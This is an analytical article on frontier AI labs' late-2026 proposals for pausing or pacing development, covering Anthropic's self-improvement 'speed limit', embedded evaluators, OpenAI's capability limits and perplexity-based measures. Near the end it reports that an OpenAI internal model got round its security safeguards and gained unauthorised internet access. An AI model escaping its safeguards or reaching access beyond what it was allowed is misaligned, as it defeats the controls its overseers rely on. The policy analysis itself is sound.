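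Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. By his own reasoning, though, the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, which the Institute for Progress had estimated in August at about eight months. Slowing down by a year or two would therefore require a longer lead or an agreement with China. On the institute's best-case estimate, tighter chip controls would extend the lead far enough, but labs control neither export policy nor diplomacy.

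### What the evaluators could check

Amodei said embedded evaluators would check that a lab was following its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its models behaved as intended, including during training. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic acted on this fairly quickly, agreeing in October to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would also monitor figures like the three that Anthropic had begun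 to publish: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

All three would help show whether a lab had paused. The share of computing power that goes into new models should fall sharply during a pause, and an evaluator could see where the freed chips had gone. A lab might also stop training but have its existing models carry on designing their successors, which chip inspectors would struggle to detect but the figure for AI-led research could help reveal. Anthropic expected the numbers to change if the labs coordinated on pacing.

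Evaluators can only check commitments that a lab has made, and Amodei's list of their jobs doesn't include ordering a halt. Evaluators at Anthropic also can't inspect OpenAI. For Anthropic to know that every other lab had paused, those labs would need evaluators too, preferably the same ones, so that no lab would worry that a rival had picked a lenient assessor. Amodei later noted that a White House agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, advocated similar steps across the industry.

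### David Sacks's dare

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, and others in Silicon Valley argued on 12 September that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Late that night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their support for a slowdown was either an election-season stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies being regulated.

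Sacks's two points are hard to reconcile as advice, because if slowing down hands the lead to China, American labs shouldn't do it voluntarily either. His dare makes more sense as a test of whether the CEOs meant what they said, much like Steven Sinofsky's remark in July that the labs could just stop.

Anthropic could fairly answer that it had already made a promise on its own, but that promise was to let people observe it, and Sacks was talking about speed. The marchers' pledge would have given the CEOs a reasonable reply on speed too. It needs no legislation, and because its condition includes Chinese labs, it could not have let China get ahead. It would not have satisfied someone who wanted the labs to slow down that month.

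### The campaign turns to the city

The CEOs had said they wanted help from the government, which had yet to respond. Trazzi turned instead to San Francisco's government, which his march was to ask to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

A pause of this kind would stop labs in San Francisco, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind in London and every lab in China carried on, the situation the pledge was designed to avoid. It might not even stop the San Francisco labs effectively, because a company can train a model in a data centre in another state and its researchers can work from home in Oakland. The proposal was also for a halt, although the CEOs whose words Trazzi was using had endorsed only a slower pace.

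Still, demanding a local emergency declaration made some sense as a protest. The CEOs had said for months that they needed a government to act first. A local declaration might have embarrassed larger governments into responding, and city supervisors are much easier to reach than the president. The new demand also had an enforcer, unlike the one in March.

### Four statements in five days

Between 30 November and 4 December, all the labs on the July route issued new statements about limiting AI development. Amodei published a sequel to his essay on the morning of Monday 30 November. Later that day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, and Hassabis endorsed an appeal by the British prime minister. On Friday, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to a proposal from OpenAI on how to measure the limits.

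| Statement | Does it promise a pause? | On what condition? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 30 November | No, though Anthropic "would stop" in one case | If Anthropic came to believe that nobody can build AI safely | Anthropic itself; a government agency would enforce the speed limits he wants in law |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | No, but labs would hold at each capability limit | Until a lab had shown that its safeguards were adequate | The labs, through shared standards that they have yet to agree |
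| Hassabis, 30 November | No | None; he supports human oversight and standards that change as AI does | Governments, if they agree on the British plan |
| Kaplan, 4 December | No | None; he discusses how to measure a limit | Each lab, under the OpenAI proposal he was answering |

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Of the four leaders, Amodei rejected a pause most plainly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely.

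The marchers' condition would remove the objection about authoritarian states, since no lab in China would be training either. It would also remove most of the objection that a pause is infeasible, since every other lab would already have stopped. The remaining objections are that AI has large benefits and that it can be developed safely. Someone who believes both strongly enough could reasonably refuse to stop even if everyone else were willing. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that he expected AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people would die during a long pause who could otherwise have been saved.

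The campaigners had said that asking for the pledge would expose any reason besides competition that CEOs had for continuing, and here Amodei more or less gave one. But he was writing about pausing in general, and he might weigh the benefits differently for a six-month halt that every lab had joined.

In the same sentence, he added in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe development was impossible, "we would stop". This resembles the unilateral pause that Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and it doesn't depend on rivals. It is much vaguer than the old policy, which listed capabilities and tests. Anthropic would have to give up the belief on which its founders built the company, and nobody outside it could say when the evidence required that. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the argument that a careful lab achieves little by stopping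 alone. If AI were impossible to build safely and Anthropic stopped, its rivals would still be building it.

Much of the essay explains why Anthropic thinks its example matters. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a lab that adopts a responsible practice attracts better staff and the others copy it. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He admits that the method works best for the leading lab and that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else.

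This is a decent argument for making promises first. It applies to the marchers' pledge as well as to anything on Amodei's own list, and the pledge would require nothing of Anthropic until every other lab paused. According to Amodei's theory, if candidates began asking other labs why their CEOs hadn't made the pledge, some of those CEOs would make it.

He now preferred legislation, and proposed a federal law that would make labs assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and regulate the overall pace of frontier AI development. He wanted most of the law to be a minimum that states could exceed, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

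### A wait of two weeks

The speed limit was the most specific proposal in the essay. Amodei pointed out that labs have long used AI for routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data. The other extreme is what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build its own successor, which would build the next, with no person involved or able to follow what is happening. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this, and he wanted a rule that draws a line somewhere between the two.

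His rule would legally require a lab that trained a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer. In the meantime, Anthropic would try a voluntary 14-day version.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the offer was so inadequate that it almost left him speechless. If Anthropic were six generations of models away from losing control, he reasoned, six waits of 14 days would postpone the disaster by only 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible thing was to stop the car. He now thought he should have said 85 instead of 50.

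Even 84 days may overstate the delay, because Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that a lab makes no progress while it waits. Under Anthropic's rule, the previous model can keep working. If each new model does research twice as fast as the one before, the old model does in 14 days what the new one would have done in seven. Each wait then delays the lab by seven days, and six waits delay it by 42. Six waits of 90 days would delay it by 270 days, or about nine months. On these assumptions, the legal version would gain a useful amount of time and the voluntary one very little.

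The two-week wait has more merit than Häggström allows. Amodei presented it as an experiment and a first small step, and said that Anthropic might lengthen it. Embedded evaluators could check compliance by looking at which projects used the new model and when. Someone would have to decide whether each project aimed to improve capabilities or safety, and Anthropic would learn how hard that is before a law required every lab to do it. But two weeks is short enough that the company may hardly notice the delay.

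Häggström objected most to the gap between 14 days and 60. He reads the essay as saying that Amodei would prefer the longer wait but won't adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. A conditional promise is meant to solve this problem. Amodei could have written that Anthropic would wait 90 days as soon as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI agreed to do so. That would have been a much smaller promise than the one the marchers wanted, but with the same structure.

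Häggström himself wants Anthropic to stop even if other labs do not. People debating this position that autumn called it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander had written against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had replied in its favour. Reichstadter had demanded something very similar outside Anthropic's office in September 2025. Fourteen months later, well-known writers were debating the idea seriously, which makes the conditional pledge look moderate.

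### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable.

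Altman and Brockman said that even a perfectly aligned AI system, one whose aims match its makers', could be a problem, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, a lab could solve alignment completely and still need to stop at some point.

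They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make." Taken literally, this is a stronger commitment than the marchers demanded, because a lab that made it would have to give up superintelligence for good if control proved impossible, even if its rivals went ahead. But the marchers' pledge covers the models that labs are training now, while this commitment applies to a system that doesn't exist yet, so OpenAI can keep training better models as long as it believes people are still in charge.

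OpenAI's Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing scientific discovery, new medical treatments and defence against cyberattacks. They also said competition was useful because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The campaigners had assumed that everyone in the race would like to get out of it. Amodei and Altman had both encouraged that view at times, but on 30 November each also gave reasons for wanting to keep building.

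### How to measure a limit

A limit on capability needs a number that every lab can calculate in the same way. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next piece of text an average probability of one in eight (using the geometric mean over a long document), its perplexity on that document is 8. A better model that averages one in six has a perplexity of 6. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which falls from about 2.08 to 1.79 in this example.

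Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Labs could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

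Under Pachocki's arrangement, the leading lab would reach a limit first and wait there while the others caught up. Under the marchers' pledge, all the labs would stop at the same time, however advanced each one was. Pachocki's arrangement might therefore appeal more to a lab in second place than to the leader. It would also require each lab to stop when its own safety work fell behind, which was the idea of Anthropic's original policy, and a lab could follow it without waiting for the others.

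A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on the size of training runs. A lab can get around a size limit by finding more efficient methods, but under a perplexity limit those methods only bring it to the limit sooner. Tenobrus, a METR commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly argued that perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power because much of the recent acceleration came from using that power more efficiently. Tenobrus was less sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

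On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

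A limit on loss is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, but it could push labs towards it. Loss measures only the raw model produced by pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A lab approaching the limit could stop pre-training just short of it and put the resources it saved into reinforcement learning. That would make the finished model much better at AI research without changing its measured loss.

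Kaplan, an Anthropic executive, had said in February that it made no sense to make promises alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". His reply leaves open whether Anthropic would now accept a common limit, but it gives some support to Amodei's theory about good examples. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had thanked Pachocki for sharing OpenAI's figures and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic published its own figures within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure.

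### Hassabis and the prime minister

Hassabis said the least of the four. He reposted a statement by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, and wrote that human oversight and safety and security standards that adapt as AI changes were vital for managing its risks and realising its benefits. He said he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026).

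Burnham had warned a parliamentary committee that day that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He called this a tipping point and wanted countries to "draw a line in the sand". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four things he wanted urgent international agreement on. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

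The four guardrails don't specify where the line in the sand is or what would happen to a lab that crossed it, although the phrase suggests a point at which labs would have to stop. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, but he did not ask anyone to pause. The institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the next meeting of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in Miami. Britain would chair the group in 2027, when Burnham hoped to reach a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

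Hassabis's support for this fits what he said in Davos, that a pause would be no use "unless the whole world agrees" and that the agreement might cover minimum standards. The G20, the forum Burnham chose, includes most of the governments whose agreement would matter, among them China and the United States. If they agreed to anything there, it would probably be minimum standards rather than a pause.

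The timing suggests that the labs influenced the appeal as well as endorsing it. Burnham had spoken to Hassabis and Amodei two days earlier and asked both how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Altman later that week or soon after.

### What had slowed by early December

Anthropic had slowed down the most visibly. It put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. Amodei stressed that no safety incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay. It let the company move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also held back full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times.

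OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September. Lotz reports that it did so after an internal model got round its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Like the July delay, this one was a response to something that had already gone wrong, and OpenAI would have had good reason to stop and fix it even if no CEO had written an essay about pacing.

Each company acted without waiting for the other or for an antitrust waiver. Both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and accepted some of it. This weakens the claim that a lab can't slow down alone, but only for delays of a few weeks or months. A lab can probably make up a six-week delay, but it would fall behind its competitors if it stopped indefinitely.

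Anthropic now also answered to public shareholders. It had listed on the Nasdaq earlier in November in a record-breaking debut, and its shares had since dipped below their $83 offering price. On the morning the company announced the delay and the 14-day wait, the shares rose about 8%, to $98.85. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not panic.

It is much less clear that AI progress as a whole had slowed. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without AI's help. At that rate, the company would have to stop all work for about six weeks in every twelve to return to its unassisted pace. It had delayed one stage of training for one model, while its researchers and their AI systems continued other work. Anthropic's progress in early December was therefore probably still faster than it would have been without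 AI's help.

Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January. Anthropic would judge this itself, and it could resume training in the new year whether or not OpenAI, Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI had slowed down.
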